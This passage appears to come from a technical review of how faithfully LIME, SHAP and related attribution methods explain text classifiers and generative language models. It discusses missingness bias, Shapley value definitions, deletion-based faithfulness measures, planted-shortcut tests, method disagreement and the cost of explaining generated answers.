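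One remedy is to train the model on shortened texts as well as whole ones. On average across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points. On shortened texts, accuracy rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost vanished. Anyone who can retrain the model before deployment can use this remedy, but people who use a model through another company's interface usually cannot retrain it. Retraining a copy only to explain it would produce explanations of the copy, not of the deployed model.

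### Current language models

BERT is small by current standards, and larger models might cope better with missing words. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on inputs without certain classes of words. In the main tasks, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. They measured the share of above-chance accuracy that survived:

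$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{perturbed}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}$$

Here *s* is accuracy and *c* is the accuracy expected from guessing. With three labels, a model whose accuracy falls from 83% to 58% keeps about half of its above-chance performance.

After all nouns were removed, the systems that answered without first reasoning kept between 36% and 72% on MNLI, a widely used set of sentence pairs. They kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models. Size made little difference. OLMo 3 kept 68% on MNLI with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion.

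DeepSeek-V4-Pro also gave its most common answer more often when nouns were removed, to 87% of the MNLI pairs compared with 52% of the intact ones. Correcting for this constant preference raised its retained performance from 22% to 49%, so much of the apparent loss was a drift towards one answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not compute attribution scores, but if removing many nouns pushes the output towards one label regardless of what the nouns mean, LIME and SHAP will divide that push among the nouns as if it were evidence about their content.

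A model's performance after words are removed also depends on which words remain. In MNLI, "not", "no" and "never" often signal that the second sentence contradicts the first. The researchers collected 368 new pairs that none of the models could have seen, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. When only nouns and verbs remained, which also removed "not", the seven models tested kept 42% to 59% of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs and 62% to 74% on the others. A noun can therefore seem unimportant because a remaining "not" is enough for the model to predict the same label.

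Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, call this kind of drift missingness bias, and measure it by comparing how often a model predicts each class before and after removal:

$$\text{bias}=\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The share of predictions for class *k* is *p*ₖ on intact inputs and *q*ₖ on perturbed ones. The bias is zero if the shares stay the same, and about 0.19 if a classifier labels 50% of intact reviews favourable but 80% of shortened ones.

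They are more optimistic about the problem than Hase and colleagues. They do not change the model but rescale its raw output scores, using a small formula fitted so that predictions on perturbed inputs match the model's predictions on the intact ones. This reduced the bias on medical images, tables and text, including exam questions given to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They conclude that the bias is often a superficial feature of the outputs. But their evidence that the correction improves LIME and SHAP comes from brain scans, not text. The fitting also assumes that removing part of an input should not change the prediction, whereas a text that has lost its decisive word may deserve a different label. Finally, the correction needs the raw scores, which some commercial models do not provide.

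### True to the model or true to the data

For SHAP, the meaning of absence is part of the value function. Let *x* be the text, *S* the set of units that remain, and *X* a text drawn at random from the data. Two definitions are common:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

The marginal version keeps the units in *S* and fills the gaps from other texts regardless of context, so it might test the model on "The plot is Tuesday dull". The conditional version averages only over texts that contain the units in *S*, so its fillings fit the context. Using a mask symbol is an extreme case of the marginal version, with a single reference text made entirely of masks.

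The earlier example of "acting" showed that the conditional version can credit a word the model ignores. Adding word *i* to a coalition changes the conditional value by

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S,\,X_i=x_i]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

This can differ from zero even if *f* never uses word *i*, because the word changes which other words are likely. The marginal value would stay the same.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is better in general. A bank that wants to know whether its model uses an applicant's postcode needs scores that are true to the model, because credit for an unused feature would be a false alarm. A biologist looking for genes associated with a disease may want scores that are true to the data, which can also credit genes the model did not use.

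Someone deciding whether a model had good reasons for a prediction is closer to the bank's position, which favours the marginal version. But this version is also more vulnerable to the off-distribution argument because, as *shapr* (2025) points out, it tests implausible combinations. The conditional version avoids them, but it credits words for the other words they tend to appear with. It also requires the probability of every possible way to fill in the removed words. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that these probabilities are typically unknown and have to be approximated.

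### Fluent replacements from a language model

*LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the perturbed texts, guided by the classifier's responses so that the texts cover all its classes. Unlike LIME's shortened texts, these can contain words that are not in the original. LLiMe also suggests edits that would change the classifier's decision.

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object in *LIME-LLM* that a free paraphrase changes vocabulary, tone and grammar together, so a surrogate cannot show which change mattered. Their method first fixes which words to keep. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiment, then fills the remaining positions and leaves the kept words unchanged. It does this 20 times per text, with half of the fillings meant to preserve the classifier's label and half meant to push it towards another. For example, if "The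 plot is" is kept from "The plot is not dull", a filling meant to preserve the label might produce "The plot is very clever", and one meant to change it might produce "The plot is quite tedious". LIME-LLM then fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but gives more weight to texts that resemble the original in meaning as well as in wording.

The test used BERT classifiers and 150 short texts that they had classified correctly, 50 from each of three tasks. It compared each method's scores with the words that people had marked as reasons for the label. The measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random scores would get about 0.5. The last two rows show results from the same experiment with other generating models.

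| Method | Film reviews | Toxic posts | Faulty grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP with grouped words | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| LIME-LLM, GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.550 | 0.578 |
| LIME-LLM, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.682 | 0.659 | 0.544 |

LIME-LLM improves on LIME in every column, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret. Mihaila and colleagues explain LIME's result on grammar by saying that broken samples give no signal when the task is to spot broken sentences. But having no signal would give a score of about 0.5, and LIME's score of 0.255 means that it consistently ranked the marked words below the others. This may have more to do with how the test handled negative scores or unselected words than with fluency.

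Agreement with people's choices is also evidence of plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation seems, and not of faithfulness. The distinction matters here because LIME-LLM, when it tries to change the label, replaces words that its generating model treats as likely to be decisive, such as strong sentiment words. If a classifier relied on "Posting", as in the newsgroup study, and the generator left that word unchanged, the surrogate would have little evidence of its influence. The explanation could then look sensible while missing the fault that LIME was designed to expose.

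The scores therefore depend on a second model as well as the one being explained. On film reviews, changing the generator from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1 lowered agreement from 0.681 to 0.578 with the same classifier and texts. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the toxic posts, probably because of the generator's safety filters. Running time is a smaller concern for short texts, since LIME-LLM took about 23 seconds per explanation. Nobody has yet tested it on long texts, where it would have to estimate hundreds of scores from 20 samples.

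### Models that do receive broken text

Defenders of deletion can reply that real inputs are often broken. People type search queries without grammar, nurses write clipped notes, and speech recognition drops words. If a model has to work on such inputs, users need to know how it behaves on them. Large language models also tolerate heavy cuts. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) removed an average of 65% of the characters from prompts containing worked examples without changing the content of the models' outputs. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B tolerated the deepest cuts, averaging 86% and 79%.

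That experiment used highly repetitive prompts and looked for text that could be removed without changing the output. LIME and SHAP, by contrast, remove words whether they are redundant or decisive. An unchanged output also does not prove that a model has handled a fragment sensibly, as the one-word question "did" showed.

The reply holds where the perturbed text resembles the incomplete text that a model receives in use. A nurse who shortens "The patient has no fever" to "no fever" keeps the "no", but random deletion will sometimes leave only "fever". A classifier trained on clipped notes will treat that fragment as an ordinary report of a fever, so the score for "no" correctly reflects its importance. By contrast, deleting half the words of a legal contract produces text unlike anything a contract classifier would normally receive.

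A developer can find out which case applies by removing more and more words and checking how the model's accuracy and mix of predicted classes change. The developer can also run the explanation twice, once deleting words and once replacing them with fluent alternatives. If "not" ranks first in one run and tenth in the other, its rank depends on how words are removed, which a reader who sees only one ranking cannot tell.

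## How an explanation is checked against the model

Two ways of removing words can give different rankings, and it is hard to tell which ranking describes the model better because researchers rarely know which words a neural network used. They therefore compare explanations with people's judgements, delete the highlighted words to see how the model's output changes, or train a model to depend on a cue they have chosen. Only some of these checks test the first premise, that the scores are faithful to the model.

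### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing an explanation's faithfulness with its plausibility, or how convincing it is, since an explanation can have either one without the other.

Suppose the newsgroup classifier labels a message "atheism" because of the header word "Posting", but an explanation highlights "God" and "belief". The explanation is plausible, but the model did not use those words. This breaks the first premise, and a reader who accepts the label will do so for reasons the model did not use. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest such an explanation may be the worst case for a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation shows how the model reached it.

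The opposite mismatch occurs when the explanation highlights words that look odd but that the model did use. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites film-review classifiers that largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A faithful explanation would highlight "3" and "10", not the remarks about the acting. A reader might dismiss the two numbers as a poor reason, although a rating is an excellent guide to the reviewer's opinion. The third premise then fails because the reader has misjudged the reason. If the odd cue really is a poor reason, like "Posting", but the label happens to be right, the fourth premise fails instead.

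Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation or human labels. Anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it would already understand the model. They list Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper, which compared scores with the way people divide credit, among the papers that don't clearly separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people.

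They also rule out judging faithfulness by how well people perform with an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the explanations of correct answers would seem more convincing, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The four premises are therefore only one route to calibrated trust, and a successful user study does not prove that the first premise holds.

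Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, since an explanation simplifies the model and loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that finding another counterexample to a method achieves little, and call for measures of how faithful a method is. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions.

### Deleting the highlighted words

A common measure of degree comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. Let *m*(*x*)ⱼ be the probability that the model gives its predicted category *j* for text *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted words. Then

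$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

where *x* \ *r* is the text without the highlighted words. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction weakens when its words are gone. It has low sufficiency, because its words alone are nearly enough for the prediction. The table compares two one-word explanations of the earlier review, "Dull plot, but the acting is superb", which the classifier rated favourable with probability 0.80. The outputs are invented.

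| Highlighted word | Output without it | Output on it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| "acting" | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

LIME and SHAP give every word a score, so the tester must decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues separately removed the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results. They compared LIME with gradients and attention. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each token's embedding, and attention is the set of weights a network uses to combine information from different tokens. The table gives comprehensiveness for five of the datasets.

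| Task | Average tokens | LIME | Gradients | Attention | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (e-SNLI) | 16 | 0.437 | 0.180 | 0.105 | 0.081 |
| Fact-checking | 327 | 0.212 | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| Film reviews | 774 | 0.187 | 0.142 | 0.129 | 0.058 |
| Yes/no questions about an article | 3,583 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Findings of clinical trials | 4,761 | 0.006 | 0.046 | −0.002 | −0.001 |

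LIME did best on the shorter texts, but on the clinical trials it was barely better than random. Length may not be the only cause, because the researchers could not run BERT on the two longest datasets and used a weaker model instead. They observe that models that do badly at a task also tend to yield poor word rankings.

On the film reviews, the more plausible explanation was the less faithful one. Attention matched the passages people had marked more closely than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 and 0.259 for random scores. But deleting LIME's top words weakened the prediction more than deleting attention's.

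LIME's lead should be treated with some caution because the comprehensiveness test resembles LIME's own method. Both delete words and measure the change in the model's output. A program that tried every set of five words, and highlighted the set whose removal lowered the output most, would by definition get the highest possible comprehensiveness for five words. LIME approximates this kind of search. If a classifier treats any ungrammatical text as unfavourable, and deleting "the" from a review breaks a sentence, LIME will give "the" a high score. The test will then delete "the", and the fall in output will seem to confirm that score. But both results come from the damaged text, so they don't show that the model relied on "the" in the intact review. A gradient method that ignored the word would still score lower on the test.

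The test is still worth running on LIME because a surrogate with one number per word can fit the model badly, and the test can reveal this, as it may have done for the clinical trials. But it is a biased way to compare LIME with methods that never delete anything.

Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) reject complete deletion as an inaccurate test of faithfulness in *EvalxNLP*, a software toolkit for comparing explanation methods. Their "soft" versions of the two measures instead drop some of the numbers in a token's embedding. In their test on a film-review classifier, DeepLIFT, which traces differences in the network's internal activity back to the input, had the best faithfulness scores overall, and SHAP had the best plausibility scores. The soft measures may themselves favor DeepLIFT over LIME, because partly altered embeddings are closer to what DeepLIFT works with than to LIME's missing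 words. The toolkit can also use a language model to describe the scores in prose, which may make an explanation more convincing but cannot make it more faithful.

### Shortcuts with a known answer

Bastings and colleagues avoided both human judgement and deletion by training models whose reasons they knew. They added invented tokens to the vocabulary, inserted them into copies of real texts, and labelled the copies by a fixed rule. There were three rules:

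- Single token: one of two invented tokens is present, and it determines the label.
- Token in context: the same tokens determine the label, but only if a further invented token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the label depends on which comes first.

Models trained on the mixture were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts with planted tokens. Models trained on the original data were only 50% accurate on the same texts, so the high accuracy could only have come from the planted tokens.

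An explanation passes if it ranks the planted tokens at the top. Precision is the share of planted tokens ranked there, so a method that finds one of two scores 0.5. The table shows precision for BERT, with the range across two sets of film reviews and one set of online comments. LIME used 3,000 perturbations and replaced removed words with a symbol for an unknown word.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
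|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

When a single token decided the label, LIME nearly always found it, which supports the 2016 finding that LIME can expose a cue like "Posting". The other rules involved two tokens, and LIME often missed one of them. A developer who saw only one would wrongly conclude that it triggers the label by itself.

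Using more perturbations helped up to a point. For ordered pairs in the longer film reviews, LIME's precision rose from 0.44 with 100 perturbations to 0.70 with 1,000, but only to 0.71 with 3,000. LIME's default of deleting words did worse on average than replacing them with a symbol.

No method did best on every model. On an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence, the size of the gradient scored only 0.50 to 0.56 on the two-token rules, while LIME scored 0.66 to 0.85. Small choices within a method also mattered. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of measuring its overall size cut precision on single tokens from 0.99 to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think this averaging explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single planted tokens only 12% to 13% of the time.

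These are among the best tests of the first premise for LIME on text, though they did not include SHAP. The planted tokens were more decisive than most naturally occurring cues, and each result came from a single training run. The tests also don't check whether a person would notice the token a method ranks first.

The image study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which people missed false cues they had not been warned about, also measured false alarms. The researchers added a tag to pictures and explained the predictions of a faulty model, which relied on the tag, and a normal model, which did not. They compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Across three tasks and four gradient-based methods, scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the faulty model and from 0.41 to 0.81 for the normal one, so the explanations often made the normal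 model look as if it relied on the tag too. For dog photographs explained with plain gradients, the normal model's maps matched the ideal slightly better than the faulty model's (0.76 against 0.71).

In the user study, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a model. Unwarned participants gave the faulty model a median of 4 without explanations and 3 with each kind of explanation. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate but not reject the model, which is a less bleak result than a simple failure to detect the cue. One kind of explanation, a ranking of influential training examples, also lowered the median for the normal model from 4 to 3.

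*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more hopeful answer. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown false cues. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations from models with and without a false cue. A measurable difference shows that the explanations contain information about the fault, but not that a developer could find it, because a developer usually has no fault-free model for comparison. Text adds another obstacle, since LIME and SHAP can highlight only words that are present. A reader who checks ten messages without "Posting" will learn nothing about the model's reliance on that word.

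### When methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues show four explanations of one BERT prediction about a film review. The word "eastwood" scores highest by gradient size, lowest by LIME and by gradient × input, and in the middle by Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names could not tell whether the example supported the suspicion.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought it meaningless to compare raw scores, since LIME and SHAP scores measure different things. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs.

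The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features in the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other pair by pair. If one method ranks the top three features as "superb", "acting", "dull" and another ranks them as "dull", "superb", "acting", feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0.

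One study applied six explanation methods to an LSTM that sorted news sentences by topic, and compared the top 11 words from each method, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The measure is very strict, and two random rankings of 44 words would score only about 0.02, so the disagreement is less severe than the low scores suggest. Even so, few words had the same rank in both methods' lists. LIME's rank correlation with other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was between 0.2 and 0.4.

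On photographs, by contrast, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. Those explanations scored whole regions of a picture, so the number of units scored may explain much of the difference. Krishna and colleagues also suspect that disagreement grows with the number of features. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, although the researchers found that using more than 500 perturbations per sentence changed the scores little. Methods may also favour certain words or positions regardless of what the model does, which *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) investigates.

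Krishna and colleagues studied how people choose between conflicting explanations by showing pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies. The explanations were for predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend, based on seven facts about the defendant. When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient × input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another 32% were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better.

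People who choose between explanations by intuition pick the more plausible one, with no evidence that it is more faithful to the model. If the model has a strange fault, they will favour the explanation that hides it. Asked about their own work, 14 participants said they had met disagreements between explanations. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way to decide, and only 14% proposed measuring faithfulness. The study was small and used tabular data, but the choice is no easier with text.

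Defenders of these methods can reply that they disagree because they measure different things. Gradients measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, LIME describes the model's behavior on many shortened texts, and SHAP divides the output among the words. Two correct results can even have opposite signs, as the Shapley value of "good" and the effect of deleting it did in the "not good" example.

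This reply explains some of the disagreement. It works less well for planted tokens, which decide the label and should come first in any list of the model's main reasons. Gradient × input found only 29% of the single tokens planted in short film reviews when applied to BERT. It may have measured its own quantity correctly, but that quantity didn't help explain why the text got its label. Bastings and colleagues add that most methods claim to identify the features most relevant to a prediction, so their developers cannot easily fall back on their own definitions of importance. Even where the reply holds, the second premise is doubtful, because a reader has to know which quantity the coloured words represent.

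*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This could spare developers some confusion. But explanations that agree aren't necessarily faithful to the model, since two methods can make the same error, and the approach helps only people who can train the model themselves.

### LIME on four sizes of DeBERTaV3

If LIME is faithful and larger models reason better, LIME's explanations of larger models might look more sensible. Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*. They used four versions, with 22 to 304 million parameters, of DeBERTaV3, a language model related to BERT. They explained 100 predictions from each of three datasets. Two contain sentence pairs, and the third, CoS-E, contains commonsense questions with five possible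 answers.

The measure of faithfulness was comprehensiveness, computed by removing the top 10%, 30% and 50% of tokens. The measure of plausibility was the overlap between the words in the explanation and the words people had marked, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. If each set has five words and they share two, the overlap is 2 out of 8, or 0.25. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models.

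| Dataset | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Overlap with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.8% to 90.2% | 0.785 to 0.823 | no marked words |
| e-SNLI | 92.0% to 93.2% | 0.726 to 0.778 | 0.282 to 0.256 |
| CoS-E | 33.1% to 37.8% | 0.304 to 0.391 | 0.233 to 0.230 |

Accuracy and comprehensiveness rose with model size, while overlap with the words people marked stayed flat. A more accurate model may rely on words that people would not mark, and a faithful explanation would then have low overlap. The flat overlap is therefore not enough to conclude, as Heyen and colleagues do, that LIME's explanations are to some extent out of line with the models' internal processes. The CoS-E figures are especially hard to interpret because the models got most of the questions wrong. LIME explained the answers the models gave, whereas people had marked words that supported the right answers, so a faithful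 explanation of a wrong answer need not match those words.

The rise in comprehensiveness is weak evidence too. On MNLI the rise is about as large as the statistical uncertainty, and it is clearly larger only on CoS-E. A more confident model also starts from a higher probability, so that probability can drop more when words are removed.

Heyen and colleagues identify a flaw in their own measure. Many of the sentence pairs are neutral, meaning that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. If the pair is "A man plays the guitar" and "The man is famous", deleting "famous" leaves the pair neutral, so comprehensiveness will be low even if that word made the model choose the label. The neutral pairs did score lower than the contradictory ones. The study therefore shows that LIME's highlights were no more plausible for the larger of these fairly small models, but it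 does not show whether the highlights were faithful.

### A ranking based partly on human agreement

Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025) judge LIME more favourably in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*. They tested five explanation methods on five language models, using film reviews and tweets, and averaged four measures into a combined score. LIME came first or close to first throughout. None of the four measures checks whether deleting the highlighted words changes the prediction, and none uses a planted cue.

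Human-reasoning agreement compares the top-ranked words with those chosen by three machine-learning experts for 100 texts from each dataset. LIME scored between 0.70 and 0.97 on film reviews, and SHAP between 0.41 and 0.66. This metric measures only plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard.

Robustness is the average change in a word's score after a small edit to the text, so lower values are better. LIME's values on film reviews were between 0.006 and 0.009. But the formula does not adjust for the size of the scores, so it favors methods that produce small ones. The rough calculation given earlier put the average LIME score in a text of 200 distinct words at about 0.0025, so a change of 0.006 could be larger than the score itself.

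Consistency measures whether copies of a model with similar attention weights also receive similar explanations. The attention-based method scored 0.9999 everywhere, as expected, because its explanations are made from the attention weights. Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers have questioned whether attention is faithful, so agreement with attention proves little about LIME. The last measure, contrastivity, gives a method a higher score for highlighting different words for different categories, whether or not the model used those words.

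Human agreement accounts for much of LIME's lead. For the smallest model, TinyBERT, on film reviews, LIME's combined score is 0.155 above SHAP's. Without human agreement, the average of the other three measures puts LIME ahead by 0.053. Some of the published combined scores also don't match their components. For BERT-base on film reviews, LIME's four components average 0.847, but the paper reports 0.876.

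Even the plausibility result is hard to reconcile with other work. Mersha and colleagues report that LIME's explanations matched people's judgments more closely as models grew, apart from a dip at BERT-base, but Heyen and colleagues found no such trend. In *ERASER*, LIME matched the marked passages of film reviews only slightly better than random scores, and in the LIME-LLM experiment its agreement on film reviews was also close to chance. The studies used different models, texts and ways of marking words, and those choices evidently affect LIME's score at least as much as LIME's own properties do.

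## Why generated answers are harder to explain

LIME and SHAP explain a numerical output, such as the probability a classifier assigns to a category. A language model that summarises a report or answers a question produces a sequence of tokens instead. It usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to a different answer next time. Two answers can also have the same content with almost no words in common. To attribute an answer to parts of the prompt, someone must first decide how to turn the answer into a number, and the attribution scores depend on that decision.

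### Turning an answer into a number

Suppose a doctor gives a model six documents about a drug and asks whether patients can take it. The model answers, "The drug is safe." An explanation method scores the documents by removing some of them and using a value function to measure how much of the original answer remains.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compare six value functions for generated text. Only one uses the probabilities of the model being explained. It is the average log-probability of the original answer:

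$$v(S)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x_S)$$

Here *y*ₜ is token *t* of the original answer, *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the sequence of tokens before it, ℓ is the number of tokens, and *x*ₛ is the prompt with only the units in *S*. The value measures how likely the model would be to write the original answer from *x*ₛ, so the model does not write a new one.

Log-probability reflects wording as well as content. Removing an instruction to write full sentences may make the model more likely to answer "Yes, it is", which lowers the log-probability of the original answer even though the doctor would learn the same thing from both. Averaging over tokens can also hide a change in a decisive word. Suppose a 300-token answer contains the word "not", and removing one document lowers the probability of "not" from 0.90 to 0.01. The log-probability of that token falls by 4.5, but the average falls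 by only 0.015. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) suggests splitting a long answer into factual statements and explaining each one. In a ten-token statement, the same change would lower the average by 0.45.

The other five functions need only text. The model writes a new answer to the shortened prompt, and another program compares it with the original answer. One common comparison turns each answer into an embedding and takes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so a score of 1 means they point in the same direction.

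Cosine similarity can be high for sentences with opposite meanings and low for sentences with similar ones. If the vectors are simple word counts, "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" have a cosine of 0.89. "The drug is safe" and "Patients can take it without harm" have a cosine of 0 because they share no words. Neural embeddings place many paraphrases close together, but they can also place a sentence close to its negation, because the two share a topic and most of their words.

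Suppose an embedding gives a similarity of 0.92 for the negated sentence and 0.80 for the paraphrase. If removing a document reverses the conclusion and removing an instruction changes only the phrasing, the similarity falls by 0.08 for the document and 0.20 for the instruction. The explanation would then rank the instruction above the document. BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that Wang and colleagues use when they cannot obtain probabilities, has the same weakness.

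A model trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another should handle negation better, and one of the six functions uses the log-odds from such a model. A developer can also ask a second language model to judge whether two answers agree. A good judge would recognise both the negation and the paraphrase, but it adds another model call for every coalition, and its mistakes directly affect the attribution scores. A judge instructed to rate overall quality instead of agreement may also give a high rating to a well-written answer with the opposite conclusion.

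Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how much the choice of function changes the rankings, using 1,000 news summaries by a small model, DistilBART. Embedding similarity and BERTScore, which matches each token to its closest counterpart in the other answer, produced similar rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. Log-probability agreed much less with the five text-based functions, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.58. In a question-answering test with another model, these correlations were between 0.44 and 0.47.

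The paper recommends log-probability where it is available, because its rankings held up well whichever function was used to check them. But when 88 machine-learning practitioners were shown explanations of summaries, 57% thought BERTScore better explained how the model had produced the summary, and 35% chose log-probability. As the paper acknowledges, the survey measures perception, so it is evidence of plausibility. The explanations that practitioners found more plausible were not the ones the removal test favoured.

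### The cost of an explanation

With 500 coalitions and a 300-token answer for each, a model has to generate 150,000 tokens for a single explanation. At 100 tokens per second, one answer at a time, this takes 25 minutes. Running the requests in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. The model also has to process each shortened prompt. If the context (the documents or other material supplied with the question) has 10,000 tokens and the average coalition keeps half of them, this adds 2.5 million input tokens.

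Scoring the original answer avoids generating a new one. A model writes new tokens one at a time, but it can calculate the probabilities of 300 existing tokens in a single pass. The model still has to read the context.

This option requires the probability of every token in the original answer, including tokens the model would no longer choose. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that a list of the few most likely tokens may not be enough, because removing an important document can make the original wording very improbable. The hosted service they used returned these probabilities for Granite-3.3-8B but not reliably for DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3's weights are public. Two other attribution methods, TokenShapley and HETA, need values from inside the model, so they are not model-agnostic.

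### Random answers and the Shapley axioms

TokenSHAP, which Goldshmidt and Horovicz introduced in 2024, applies Shapley values to a prompt and needs only the model's text output. It removes random sets of tokens from the prompt, has the model answer each shortened version, and estimates each token's Shapley value from the similarity between the new answers and the original. The computation required grows with the number of shortened prompts, since the model must generate an answer to each one.

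In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) say that TokenSHAP needs less computation and agrees more closely with human intuition, but that its random sampling makes the scores unstable. They also examine randomness in the language model's answers. The Shapley axioms assume that each coalition has one fixed value, but a language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same coalition.

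Suppose a prompt has two parts, A and B, and the model's answers have a similarity to the original answer of 0.2 for an empty prompt, 0.5 for B alone, and 1.0 for the full prompt. The Shapley calculation uses the similarity for A alone twice, once when A is added to the empty prompt and once when B is added to A. If the model generates a new answer each time, and the similarities are 0.6 and then 0.4, both parts get a score of 0.45. These scores add up to 0.90, but the efficiency property requires a total of 0.80, the similarity for the full prompt minus the similarity for the empty one. If the software stores the first answer and reuses it, A gets 0.45 and B gets 0.35, which add up to the required 0.80.

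Naudot and colleagues prove which axioms hold for each of four ways of implementing the calculation. The last column gives the number of model runs needed for a prompt with ten units.

| Implementation | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer whenever a coalition recurs | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| One stored answer per coalition | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
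| Sliding window of three units | No | No | Yes | About 64 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

The sliding window calculates Shapley values for three neighbouring units while keeping the rest of the prompt, then moves one unit and repeats. Each unit's final score is its average Shapley value over the windows that contain it. Leave-one-out removes each unit once and records the change.

The two positive results in the first row are weaker than they look. Naudot and colleagues prove that a unit scores zero if adding it never changes the observed values, but acknowledge that this condition may rarely hold. When answers vary at random, adding even an irrelevant word will usually seem to change at least one of those values.

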